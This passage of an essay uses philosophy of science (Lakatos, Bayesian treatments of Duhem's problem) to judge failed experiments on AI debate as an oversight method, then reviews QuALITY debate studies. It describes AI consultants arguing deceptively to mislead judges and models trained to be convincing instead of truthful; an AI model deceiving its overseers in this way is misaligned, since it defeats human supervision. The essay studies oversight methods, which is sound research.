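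Suppose the defender had said instead that debate works, but not for law. That would explain the null result by giving up part of the original claim, and it would predict nothing new.

A prediction must also be one that a rival view would not make. Suppose the defender says that the debaters were too weak, and a stronger model then raises the judges' accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent. A sceptic about debate might have expected that too, because people usually do better with help from a more knowledgeable model. It would be more impressive if debate had not beaten consultancy before but did so once both used the stronger model. Lakatos would also not count the same result on another 200 contract-law questions as a new fact. He compares this to seeing another white swan after predicting that all swans are white. Repeating the experiment might still be worthwhile to check that the first result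 was not a fluke.

Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, distinguishes three faults that can make a change ad hoc:

1. **It predicts nothing new.** This is the usual meaning of the term, and Popper's rule already excluded such changes.
2. **It predicts something new, but none of its new predictions comes true.** Lakatos's example is the Lorentz-Fitzgerald proposal. Fitzgerald's version was testable, and experiments soon refuted it.
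3. **It has no connection with the programme's plan, even if its predictions come true.** Max Planck's first formula for heat radiation, in 1900, was a bold and testable hypothesis, but Planck himself disliked it as arbitrary.

The last fault is easy to commit in research on language models, where small changes to the instructions can affect the results. Suppose a team finds that judges do better when they read the final speeches first, and other teams confirm it. The finding would be useful, but it would do little to support the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because that idea gives no reason to expect it.

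Lakatos admits that his definitions have a loophole, because a defender can attach an unrelated prediction to a failed theory. For example, someone might say that debate failed because the judges were tired, and that next year's models will be better at chess. The prediction about chess may well come true, but that would not be evidence that the judges were tired. Lakatos therefore requires the new claim to be connected to the old one by more than being asserted alongside it. In practice, the prediction should follow from the explanation of the failure.

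### Neptune and Vulcan

Le Verrier's two proposed planets, one for Uranus and one for Mercury, were almost the same change to Newton's belt.

No rival theory gave astronomers a reason to look for a planet where Le Verrier had calculated Neptune would be. Johann Galle looked there from Berlin in September 1846 and found it on the first night. Adding a planet was theoretically progressive when Le Verrier proposed it and empirically progressive once Galle saw Neptune.

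Vulcan met the first of these standards just as well, because it made new predictions. If the planet existed, observers would sometimes see a small dark disc crossing the sun, or a point of light beside it during an eclipse. In 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported such a disc, and Le Verrier used the report to calculate an orbit. Astronomers then watched for further crossings, but the predictions failed. Two observers thought they had seen something during the eclipse of 1878, but nobody could confirm it.

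Applying Lakatos's test in 1860 could not have shown that Neptune explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit but Vulcan did not explain those in Mercury's. It could only have shown that both proposals deserved a search. Le Verrier was being scientific when he proposed Vulcan, but he would not have been if he had responded to each failed search by making the planet slightly smaller and darker, until no telescope could be expected to show it.

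The astronomer Hugo von Seeliger blamed dust near the sun, which was another change to the belt. Asaph Hall suggested in 1894 that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This was a tiny change to the hard core, and later calculations of the moon's orbit ruled it out.

Most astronomers kept Newton's theory throughout, and Lakatos thought they were right. In his view, a theory is falsified only when someone has a better one, which explains what the old theory got right, predicts new facts, and has some of those predictions confirmed. Mercury's orbit was one unsolved problem among many, and people saw it as a refutation of Newton only after Einstein's theory accounted for it.

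### Unknown at the time, or not used in the rescue

Lakatos originally counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it already. This was a problem because astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, so one of the most famous successes of general relativity did not count as progress.

Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed a different definition of novelty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a known fact can still be novel for a programme if no rival predicts it and nobody devised the programme's hard core to explain it. Lakatos accepted the change in a paper he and Zahar wrote about Copernicus.

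Zahar's definition has its own difficulty, because it seems to depend on what the theorist was trying to do. Einstein had hoped since 1907 that a new theory of gravity would explain Mercury's orbit, and it would be odd if the orbit supported his theory less because of that hope. John Worrall, another of Lakatos's former students, avoided this problem by asking whether the theorist had needed the fact to build the theory. Einstein's final equations contained no adjustable number that he had set by looking at Mercury, so their agreement with its orbit supported his theory. Hall had picked 2.00000016 because it gave the right answer for Mercury, so getting that answer was no evidence for his law.

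Worrall's version suits AI research better than Lakatos's original. Experimenters can easily change the debaters, the judge, the number of turns and the instructions, so they often find a favourable condition by trying many. Suppose a team tries twenty combinations, each with 200 questions answered after a debate and 200 without one. If debate makes no difference in any of them and judges get about 70 per cent right, the best of the twenty will on average show a gain of eight or nine percentage points by chance alone.

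That gain doesn't count as a novel fact, even though nobody knew about it before the search, because the team used it to choose the combination, just as Hall used Mercury to choose his exponent. If they now say that debate works under those conditions, they need other evidence. They could get it by keeping the same settings and trying them on new questions, where a gain that was due to chance will probably disappear.

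By the same standard, a result that another team published years ago can support a rescue, as long as the rescue correctly implies that result and nobody used it to construct the rescue. This test requires no new experiment, but it isn't very reliable, because researchers read one another's papers and an old result may have influenced their choice of explanation without their noticing.

### What debate had to its credit

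Newton's supporters could look for Vulcan with some confidence because Newton's theory had already predicted so much correctly. Edmond Halley had used it to predict the return of a comet, which appeared on schedule after his death. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued that a theory should be rescued only if it has this kind of record.

According to *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary of Meehl's 1990 paper of that name, a theory is worth saving if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* quotes Meehl's description of such a theory as "having lots of money in the bank". He reasoned that if a theory had no truth in it, its riskiest predictions would come true only by a very strange coincidence. When a theory with a record of successful risky predictions fails a test, it is reasonable to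 suspect an auxiliary first.

The predictions have to be risky. Lakatos quotes Meehl's complaint that better experiments make it harder for a theory to pass in physics and easier in psychology. A physicist usually predicts a particular value, so a more precise measurement is more likely to show that the value is wrong. A psychologist often predicts only that two groups will differ. Almost any two groups differ a little, so with enough data the psychologist has a good chance of being right whatever the theory's merits.

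"Debate will beat consultancy" predicts only the direction of a difference, as the psychologist's predictions do. A team that uses a language model as the judge might be able to run 200,000 questions under each protocol, and would then very probably detect a true difference of half a point. A difference that small would be of little use to anyone supervising a dangerous system. Predicting a gain of at least ten points would be riskier, and predicting which questions will show the gain would be riskier still.

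Before the first null results with human judges, debate had earned little credit for predicting anything new, and it had no success comparable to predicting the return of Halley's comet. Its theorem was about ideal players, so it didn't count as a successful prediction about real ones. The experiment with handwritten digits deserves some credit because it could have failed, but Irving and colleagues designed the game themselves, and its success depended on the rule that made the liar commit to an answer.

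By Meehl's standard, then, defenders of debate could not use the idea's track record to excuse an early failure. That seems right, but concluding that they should have given up would be too harsh. Every new idea starts without a track record, which is why Lakatos wanted people to treat young programmes leniently. A reasonable compromise is to test a young idea's rescues, especially when the tests take few resources, without assuming that the rescues are probably correct. Later successes can add to the idea's credit, provided they also come from risky predictions.

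### How long to wait

Lakatos never said how long a programme may go without a confirmed prediction. Paul Feyerabend objected to this in his chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's volume. He argued that a programme that looks like it is degenerating may be at the start of a long period of progress, so Lakatos's standards give no one a reason to abandon it unless he adds a time limit. Without a limit, Feyerabend thought, the standards were only a "verbal ornament". But any limit seems arbitrary, because "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

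Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not telling scientists what to work on. In his view, a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, but must not deny its poor record. "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game", he wrote, as long as the players don't deceive themselves about the risk. He wanted each side's score to be public at all times.

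But he went on to say that journals should reject most papers from people who stick to degenerating programmes, and that research foundations should refuse to fund them. For anyone who needs a grant, this advice works much like a time limit. Lakatos conceded in a footnote that editors and funders would need common sense to decide such cases. His test therefore still relies on some of Duhem's good sense, though Lakatos gives people a more definite question to apply it to.

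Researchers who apply this test can give up on a programme too early. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were a degenerating programme compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen too much from one generation to the next for heredity to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an embarrassment for Lakatos's method, although the method does allow a degenerating programme to recover.

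The encyclopedia presents Feyerabend's objection as a dilemma that Lakatos never resolved. If funders act on Lakatos's appraisals of research programmes, they will sometimes stop funding one that would have recovered, but if nobody acts on the appraisals, it is hard to see what they rule out.

I would not expect any general rule to escape this dilemma, but Lakatos's public score is useful even without one.

 

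Oversight researchers could keep score with a list of failed experiments. Each entry would give the assumption that defenders blamed, what they predicted after correcting it, and what happened. Readers could then see whether the predictions were coming true, and funders would not have to rely on the defenders' confidence.

### "Some protocol works"

After several failures, a defender of debate may fall back on the claim that *some* debate protocol lets a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. A single success would prove this claim. But no finite number of failures can refute it, even if the experiments are perfect, because there is no end to the possible protocols and the next one might work.

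Lakatos discusses a similar claim from Descartes's followers, that a clockwork mechanism lies behind every natural process. Failing to find the mechanism behind gravity doesn't refute the claim, because the mechanism may be well hidden. Lakatos did not think this made the claim unscientific. He would keep it as long as it led people to auxiliary hypotheses with confirmed new predictions, and drop it if it degenerated in the long run and there was a better rival.

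This is a sensible policy for physics, where a true theory is still worth having if it is found a century late. An oversight protocol has to be found before people need it, and they must have the resources to use it. A programme with a true core idea still fails if a working protocol exists but nobody finds it in time.

A rescue can pass Lakatos's test without making debate a practical way to oversee AI. Suppose a defender predicts that debate will help judges who spend a week on each question, and an experiment confirms it. The programme has progressed, but a company whose systems make thousands of decisions a day could hardly use the result.

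People can also abandon an engineering programme before they have a better rival. Astronomers without Newton's theory would have had no good way to predict the planets' positions, but a company without a working oversight protocol can limit what its system is allowed to do, or not use the system.

For these reasons, an engineering programme needs a budget or a deadline. A team might predict that at least one of five named protocols will beat consultancy by ten points on new questions, within two years and for less than $500,000. This claim can fail, and if it does, the programme has not delivered what its funders paid for. The failure won't show that every debate protocol is useless, or which auxiliary was false in each of the five cases.

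A deadline also lets funders answer Feyerabend's objection that they could always wait a little longer. They can refuse on the grounds that the system will be in use by then, or that the money would do more good elsewhere. They may still end a programme that would have succeeded. If circumstances change, for example if much stronger debaters become available, supporters can ask for a new budget, but they should have to make a new prediction to get it.

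### Four questions for a rescue

Suppose an experiment on debate has failed and its defenders say that the judges were too weak. Lakatos's test, with the amendments above, suggests four questions to put to them:

1. **What does the explanation predict that a sceptic would not?** "Better judges will get more answers right" is not enough, because better judges would do better under any protocol. The defenders should say how much more debate will help than consultancy, and for which judges. The prediction should follow from their account of what went wrong.
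2. **Did they use the evidence to find the explanation?** If they compared ten kinds of judge and chose the one that did best, its score can't confirm their choice. They need to test the same kind of judge on new questions.
3. **What risky predictions had the idea already got right?** A strong record makes it more reasonable to suspect the judges first. With a weak record, the explanation may still deserve a test, but nobody should assume that it is correct.
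4. **What result, by what date or at what cost, would make them stop?** They might agree to stop if debate shows no advantage with three specified kinds of judge by the end of the grant. If they can't name any such result, their funders should choose one before paying for the next experiment.

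## Dividing the blame by probability

Lakatos's test applies to a series of changes, so it gives little help in deciding how much a single failed study should lower confidence in debate. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, quotes the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who thought that Bayes's theorem could be used to answer the questions Lakatos left open. They treat probability as a measure of a person's confidence. A failed prediction lowers confidence in both the core idea and the auxiliary hypothesis, usually by different amounts. The amounts depend on how credible each was beforehand and on how likely the failure was under each combination of the two being true or false.

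### One null result

Let H be the core idea, A the auxiliary hypothesis that the test conditions were adequate, and E the result. Bayes's theorem is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the confidence someone has in H before the study. P(H | E) is the posterior, the confidence they should have once they know the result. P(E | H), the likelihood, is how probable the result was if H is true. H doesn't settle that number unaided, because the result also depends on the test conditions. If H and A are independent, so that learning about one would not change anyone's confidence in the other, then:

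P(E | H) = P(E | H, A) × P(A) + P(E | H, not-A) × P(not-A)

The same expansion works for not-H, and P(E) is the average of the two likelihoods, weighted by P(H) and P(not-H).

Suppose someone gives H a prior of 0.6 and A a prior of 0.5. If both are true, they put the probability of a null result at 0.1, because a sound study of a working protocol will usually find the gain. If either is false, they put it at 0.9, which leaves a small chance of a gain by luck.

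| Combination | Prior | Chance of a null | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| H true, A false | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| H false, A true | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| H false, A false | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The products add up to 0.66, the overall probability of a null result. After one null result, the probability of H is (0.03 + 0.27) / 0.66, or about 0.45, and the probability of A is (0.03 + 0.18) / 0.66, or about 0.32.

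If the team had checked the conditions before the study, and the check had raised A to 0.9, the two rows where H is true would contribute 0.054 each, and the two where it is false would contribute 0.36 together. H would fall to 0.108 / 0.468, or about 0.23. The same null result would count much more heavily against the core idea because bad conditions would no longer be a likely explanation.

### Newton's theory and the moon

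The philosopher Jon Dorling published the standard historical example in 1979. His *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) repeats and simplifies the calculation.

Astronomers knew that the moon's motion was slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and scientists took it as a triumph for the theory. Then Adams, who had also worked on Neptune, found an error in Laplace's mathematics. The corrected prediction no longer fitted the observations, but scientists treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that nothing, such as tidal friction, was changing the earth's rotation enough to affect the moon's apparent motion.

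Dorling wanted to know whether this was rational or just stubborn. He guessed that a typical scientist of the time would have given Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6. He then needed the probability of the observed speeding-up under each combination:

- If the theory and the auxiliary were both true, it was 0, because together they ruled the observation out.
- If the auxiliary was false, it was 1/20, whether or not Newton was right. Some unknown disturbance was at work, and it had perhaps that chance of having the right direction and size.
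- If the auxiliary was true and Newton was wrong, it was 1/1000. Dorling thought that only about a fiftieth of the belief a scientist spread over Newton's rivals would go to theories that produced an effect of this kind, and those still had only a 1/20 chance of matching the figure.

The three possible combinations contribute 0.9 × 0.4 × 1/20 = 0.018 (Newton right, auxiliary false), 0.1 × 0.4 × 1/20 = 0.002 (both false) and 0.1 × 0.6 × 1/1000 = 0.00006 (Newton wrong, auxiliary true). The probability of Newton's theory therefore falls from 0.9 to about 0.897, and that of the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to 0.003. In the abstract of the 1979 paper, Dorling concluded that scientists can lose "astonishingly little" of their faith in the hard core when a prediction is refuted, as Lakatos had held.

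Newton's theory survived because his serious rivals couldn't explain the moon's motion either. Dorling had thought the theory's higher starting probability mattered a good deal, but changed his mind after looking more closely at the calculation. Even if the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary drops to 0.067.

Dorling thought that social scientists can rarely use this defence, because it is easy to find plausible rival theories that predict the awkward result. For example, Marx expected workers' living standards to fall under capitalism. They rose, as most other theories would have predicted, so the failed prediction badly damaged his theory.

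A null result in a debate experiment is much more like Marx's case than Newton's. The simplest rival to the core idea is that debate makes no difference to the judge, and this rival predicts a null outright. When the rivals fully predict the failure, Dorling's formula becomes very simple. The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and:

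new odds on H = P(not-A) × old odds on H

With Dorling's priors, the odds fall from 9 to 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, a probability of about 0.78 instead of 0.897. Defenders of debate therefore can't cite the astronomers as a precedent for dismissing a failure, even if they are as confident in debate as the astronomers were in Newton's theory.

Dorling also noticed that a failed prediction can make a theory *more* probable. Physicists testing the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents found the effect they expected, but its size was wrong by a factor of two. They accepted the theory anyway, because nobody who rejected it had any reason to expect a result even that close. Similarly, if a team predicts that debate will raise accuracy by ten points and finds a reliable gain of five, the result supports debate even though the prediction was false.

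### Strevens's formula and a lottery

Michael Strevens objected in 2001 that Dorling had avoided Duhem's problem instead of solving it. As Dietrich and Honenberger (2018), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, explain, Strevens's complaint was that Dorling's numbers contain information beyond the fact that the result refuted the theory and the auxiliary taken together. He wanted to isolate the effect of that fact alone. For independent hypotheses, this means calculating how probable H is once we learn only that H and A are not both true:

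P(H | not both) = P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A))

With priors of 0.6 for H and 0.5 for A, this gives 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, for H. The matching calculation for A gives 0.29. The formula depends only on the priors, so the more doubtful hypothesis takes more of the blame. Strevens concluded that a hypothesis should be tested only with the most probable auxiliaries available. If A starts at 0.9, the same refutation lowers H from 0.6 to 0.13.

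Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 with a lottery example. Let H be the claim that the winning ticket is one of numbers 1 to 5, or number 11. Let A be the claim that it is one of numbers 4 to 9. If there are twelve tickets, each claim has a probability of 1/2. We then learn that the winner is one of 1 to 3 or one of 6 to 9. This rules out tickets 4 and 5, the only ones that would make both claims true, so it refutes H and A together. But of the seven tickets left, three make H true and four make A true, so the probability of H falls to 3/7 while the probability of A rises to 4/7.

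Strevens's formula can't produce this difference, because it uses only the fact that tickets 4 and 5 lost. The evidence also ruled out ticket 11, which counted against H but not A. Strevens had restricted his formula to cases without such extra effects, but Fitelson and Waterman argued that the priors then settle everything and the actual evidence makes no difference. Dietrich and Honenberger also think the restriction is too severe. I think it would be too severe for oversight experiments, where we learn far more from transcripts and individual answers than from whether the average went up.

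Dorling assumed that the theory and the auxiliary were independent, but Strevens also noted that this often fails when the auxiliary concerns the equipment used in the test. In a debate experiment, the judge is part of the equipment. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, judges are more likely to be able to follow the exchange, so A, "the judges could follow the arguments", is more probable if H is true. Suppose that, in the worked example, A has a probability of 0.7 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false, which still averages 0.5. One null result then lowers the probability of H from 0.6 to 0.36, rather than 0.45. Blaming the judges protects H less because bad judging would itself be a little surprising if H were true.

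### Five null results

If four more teams run the experiment and all get null results, how far the probability of H should fall depends on whether all five studies could have failed for the same reason.

In the first case, each study has its own conditions, and whether they were adequate is independent of whether the other studies' conditions were. The probability of a null in any one study is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5 if H is true, and 0.9 if H is false. Each null therefore multiplies the odds on H by 5/9. The odds start at 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and after five nulls they are 1.5 × (5/9)⁵, or about 0.079, which is a probability of about 0.07.

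In the second case, all five studies share the same suspected flaw. Perhaps they all recruited judges from the same website and gave them the same few minutes. The conditions were therefore adequate in all five or in none. If H is true, the probability of five nulls is 0.5 × 0.1⁵ + 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.295. If H is false, it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. The odds on H fall by half, from 1.5 to 0.75, which gives H a probability of about 0.43.

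| Null results so far | H, if conditions are independent | H, if all share one suspected flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

If any flaw is common to all the studies, the four extra ones together lower the probability of H by less than three percentage points. A hundred more would not take it below 0.43, because "debate works but these conditions were bad" predicts each null result just as well as "debate doesn't work" does. The repeated nulls do make it almost certain that H and A are not both true, so the probability of H ends up at the value given by Strevens's formula.

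One study under better conditions would be far more informative. If a sixth team checks its conditions beforehand, so that they have a 0.9 chance of being adequate regardless of what was wrong in the other studies, another null result lowers the probability of H from 0.43 to 0.13. Repeating a study with the same doubtful condition adds almost no evidence, so a critic who counts five failures against debate has to show that they didn't all have the same cause. Real studies usually fall between the two columns, since they share some conditions and differ in others.

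### Defenders and critics can both be coherent

Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, calls the calculation "Dorling's homework problem". Given any verdict that scientists reached, a Bayesian can look for priors and likelihoods that justify it. But someone who swaps the numbers for the theory and the auxiliary can use the same theorem to blame the theory instead.

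The worked example makes this easy to see. Keep the likelihoods as they were, and give two people different priors:

- A defender of debate starts with 0.9 for H and 0.3 for A. After one null, H is at 0.87 and A is at 0.08.
- A critic starts with 0.3 for H and 0.9 for A. After the same null, H is at 0.08 and A is at 0.87.

Neither has made a mistake in probability theory. They now disagree about H more than before, and they can't use the formula to decide who was right to begin with, because the priors are what they dispute.

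The defender's priors still have to fit what they predicted before the study. Someone with those priors should have expected a null, with a probability of 0.68. If the defender was publicly predicting a gain, those can't have been the real priors. In this example, a person who thinks a gain more likely than not must give H and A a joint probability above 0.5. A defender at 0.9 for H must then put A at 0.56 or higher, and even at 0.6 a null lowers H to 0.81. Asking people for their probabilities in advance would therefore keep them from falsely claiming, after a failure, that they had always doubted the judges. Defenders who really had doubted the judges all along could still blame them for the null.

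The likelihoods are also open to dispute. "H is false" covers every alternative to H, including those nobody has thought of, and Mayo points out that its likelihood is therefore hard to pin down. The worked example used 0.9 as the chance of a null if H is false, which makes sense if the alternative is that debate makes no difference. If debate instead misleads judges, a sound study would usually find a clear *drop* in accuracy. A null would then have a probability of 0.1 in good conditions and 0.9 in bad ones, or 0.5 overall, the same as if H is true. Someone who considered only this alternative should keep their probability for H at 0.6 after the null, while someone who gave the two alternatives equal weight should lower it to 0.52.

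Mayo's deeper complaint is that scientists settle such disputes with evidence rather than by describing their beliefs. They expect anyone who blames an auxiliary to produce evidence against it, which should not depend on how much anyone likes the main theory. She asks whether the claim that the auxiliary was at fault has passed a severe test, one the claim would very probably have failed if it were false. She seems right about what a defender of the main theory needs to show. Her view is also compatible with most of the arithmetic above, in which a separate check on A changed the verdict on H more than four repetitions did.

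### Sober's likelihoods

The philosopher Elliott Sober also thinks subjective priors leave the problem unsolved, since they give nobody a reason to blame one hypothesis over the other. In *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004), he tries to do without them by comparing only how probable the observation was under each combination of specific hypotheses. Of any two combinations, the observation favours the one under which it was more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

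His example is a man called Newman who takes a tuberculosis test. The test kit comes from one of two companies, and we don't know which. Each company has tried its kit on 1,000 people known to have the disease and 1,000 known not to. The Madison kit gave a positive result for 997 of the ill people and 2 of the healthy ones, and the Middleton kit for 990 and 5.

Newman tests positive. With the Madison kit, this result is about 500 times as probable if he is ill as if he is healthy. With the Middleton kit, it is 198 times as probable. The result is therefore strong evidence that he is ill, whichever kit he used and whatever the prior probability of his being ill. But it is almost no help in working out which kit he used. If he is ill, it favours Madison by 997 to 990, and if he is healthy, it favours Middleton by 5 to 2. Evidence can bear very differently on a hypothesis and an auxiliary, even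 though neither predicts anything without the other.

Sober's method gives only conditional answers in the worked example. The null result favours "debate makes no difference" over "debate helps" by nine to one if the conditions were adequate, and favours neither if they were inadequate. We can't combine these answers without a probability for A. Sober accepts that such cases exist and that Duhem's difficulty is real in them.

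The method gives a clearer answer when the suspected flaw would only weaken the effect of debate. Suppose tired judges would miss some of the benefit, so that a null result has a probability of 0.5 if debate helps and the judges were tired, and 0.9 if debate makes no difference. The null result then favours "no difference" by nine to one if the judges were fresh and by 1.8 to one if they were tired. Blaming tiredness therefore weakens the evidence against debate but doesn't remove it. A defender could remove it only by blaming a flaw that would have hidden the effect completely.

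Sober could take his numbers from trials on 2,000 people whose condition was already known. Oversight researchers have no comparable set of protocols known to work, so they cannot measure how often an experiment like theirs misses a real benefit. They can estimate the effect of chance from the number of questions, but the 0.1 and 0.9 in the worked example also depend on how large a benefit debate is supposed to have. "Debate helps" could mean a gain of two points or twenty, and Sober admits that such a broad hypothesis often has no objective likelihood. Researchers therefore have to specify the size of the benefit before they can use his method.

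He also doesn't think a solution must tell scientists which hypothesis to revise. Nothing in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury showed that a new planet would explain the first and a new theory of gravity the second. Scientists can use likelihoods to compare the alternatives only after somebody has thought of them.

### The logical problem and the epistemic problem

Dietrich and Honenberger think these proposals answer a different question from the one Duhem showed to be unanswerable. In the *logical* form of the problem, which is Duhem's, we know only that H and A together implied a result that did not occur. In the *epistemic* form, we also know something about the particular hypotheses, such as how well supported each was or how reliable the equipment was, so it can be reasonable to blame one more than the other. Dorling added priors and the performance of rival theories, Sober added the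 companies' trials, and Mayo added separate tests of the auxiliaries. Strevens wanted to add as little as possible but still needed the priors.

On this view, a solution should be judged by whether it brings in good information. Dietrich and Honenberger accept the Bayesian point that the hypotheses must differ in standing, but they worry that the probabilities are often arbitrary. They prefer approaches that examine the parts of a test separately, such as Mayo's and that of the philosopher Lindley Darden, who compares finding a fault in a theory to making a diagnosis.

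The extra information can be quite ordinary, as one of Darden's cases shows. In 1905 the geneticist Lucien Cuénot reported that crossing hybrid yellow mice produced about 2.55 yellow offspring for each one of another colour, where Mendel's theory predicted three. He also could not breed a pure yellow line. Cuénot suggested that germ cells carrying the yellow factor avoided combining with each other, while Thomas Hunt Morgan suggested that the germ cells were never pure. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little blamed the unstated assumption that all embryos were equally likely to survive, and proposed that embryos with two yellow factors died. Each explanation could account for the missing yellow mice, but Castle and Little's also implied smaller litters, and Cuénot's crosses had produced fewer young.

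The data from a failed debate experiment may contain similar clues. If judges almost never changed their minds after reading the transcripts, they may not have followed the arguments, or may not have tried. If they changed their minds often, but as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right, the false arguments were as persuasive as the true ones. Both patterns produce the same average score, but the second is much stronger evidence against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

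## The reading-comprehension studies: two failures, then successes under changed conditions

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tested debate several times on the same collection of reading questions. Debate did not help judges in the first two studies, but it did in the next two, after researchers changed the conditions. This is the clearest series of rescues in the field because researchers published the failures, explained them and tested at least some of the explanations.

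The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The question writers had read the whole story and tried to make the wrong answers tempting. Readers can usually find the right answer if they read carefully, but often miss it if they hurry.

### One turn of argument, then two

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. They cut each question down to the correct answer and one tempting wrong one. Each argument could run to 500 characters and include up to three short quotations on top of that. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, five times larger if the answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

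The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had 90 seconds per question, during which they could look through the whole story. In some tasks they had only the story, and in others they also had the quotations, with or without the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues reported accuracy for three types of question, which differed in how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Depending on the type, judges got 63 to 70 per cent right with the story alone, 72 to 74 per cent with quotations, and 68 to 72 per cent with quotations and arguments. For all three types, judges did slightly worse with the arguments than with quotations alone. Without the quotations-only condition, the team would have found a small gain over the story alone and might have credited it to debate.

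In pilot tests, time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference, and judges in the main study who had arguments to read typically finished in 57 seconds. This is partial evidence against blaming the failure on the main study's 90-second limit. Distrust of the arguments may have mattered more. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them as misleading.

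The researchers suggested another explanation, that debate may need several turns. Their writers had worked separately, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in anyone else's argument.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They took the arguments from the first study and paid professional writers to rebut them. They also found better judges by trying out 32 freelancers and keeping the best 16, and they allowed five minutes for each judgement. The judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, and they could abstain.

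Judges chose the right answer 72.8 per cent of the time after the opening arguments and 72.2 per cent after the rebuttals. With quotations but no arguments, they chose it 74.8 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed the bonuses to encourage judges to abstain when unsure. Judges abstained more, but the arguments still made no reliable difference.

The researchers also checked whether poor arguments or unresponsive rebuttals could explain the failure. Team members gave a sample of the arguments an average rating above 7 out of 10 and judged that at least 85 per cent of the rebuttals answered the opposing argument, though these were the team's own assessments. A remaining weakness was that some questions concerned matters such as a story's mood, where both answers were defensible.

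### Human debaters and a hidden story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) kept the QuALITY questions but changed most of the other conditions. Most importantly, the judge could not read the story and saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine.

Nineteen people, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debating team, alternated as debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could question both sides, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

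In the consultancies, the expert could write twice as much in each turn. With human experts, judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. With GPT-4 as the expert, they were right in 78 per cent of 87 debates and 80 per cent of 76 consultancies.

The result for human experts is encouraging but not strong. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04), and with samples of this size the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly zero to twenty points. The team started running debates in February 2023 but consultancies only in June, so the mix of people differed between the two. Adjusting for the individual judges left the result barely significant.

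Michael and colleagues suggested that debate had shown no advantage with GPT-4 because the model wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. It often repeated quotations, and the judges thought it responded poorly to its opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than for the right one (74 per cent). Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. Debate is supposed to protect judges from skilled deception, and there was little skilled deception in the GPT-4 sessions.

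### Language models that argue better

If that explanation was right, debate should beat consultancy once the models became more persuasive. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) strengthened GPT-4-Turbo by having it write 16 versions of its argument in each round. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the most persuasive version. Debates lasted three rounds. Software checked each quotation against the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

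In the main test with people, 21 judges made 953 judgements about 47 questions. They were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 78 per cent with consultancy. In a separate experiment, people who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60 per cent. As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo scored 76 per cent with debate, 54 per cent with consultancy and 48 per cent with no help.

This is better evidence than the 2023 study provides, and the prediction about stronger models seems to have come true. However, Khan and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with GPT-4 without selecting the most persuasive arguments, and debate beat consultancy there too, so greater persuasiveness may not explain why the results differed. The two teams also used different prompts, judges and rules.

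### What it means to beat consultancy

Both teams used consultancy as their main comparison. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model may learn to give convincing answers rather than true ones. A consultant who defends a false answer as persuasively as possible represents the extreme case of this problem.

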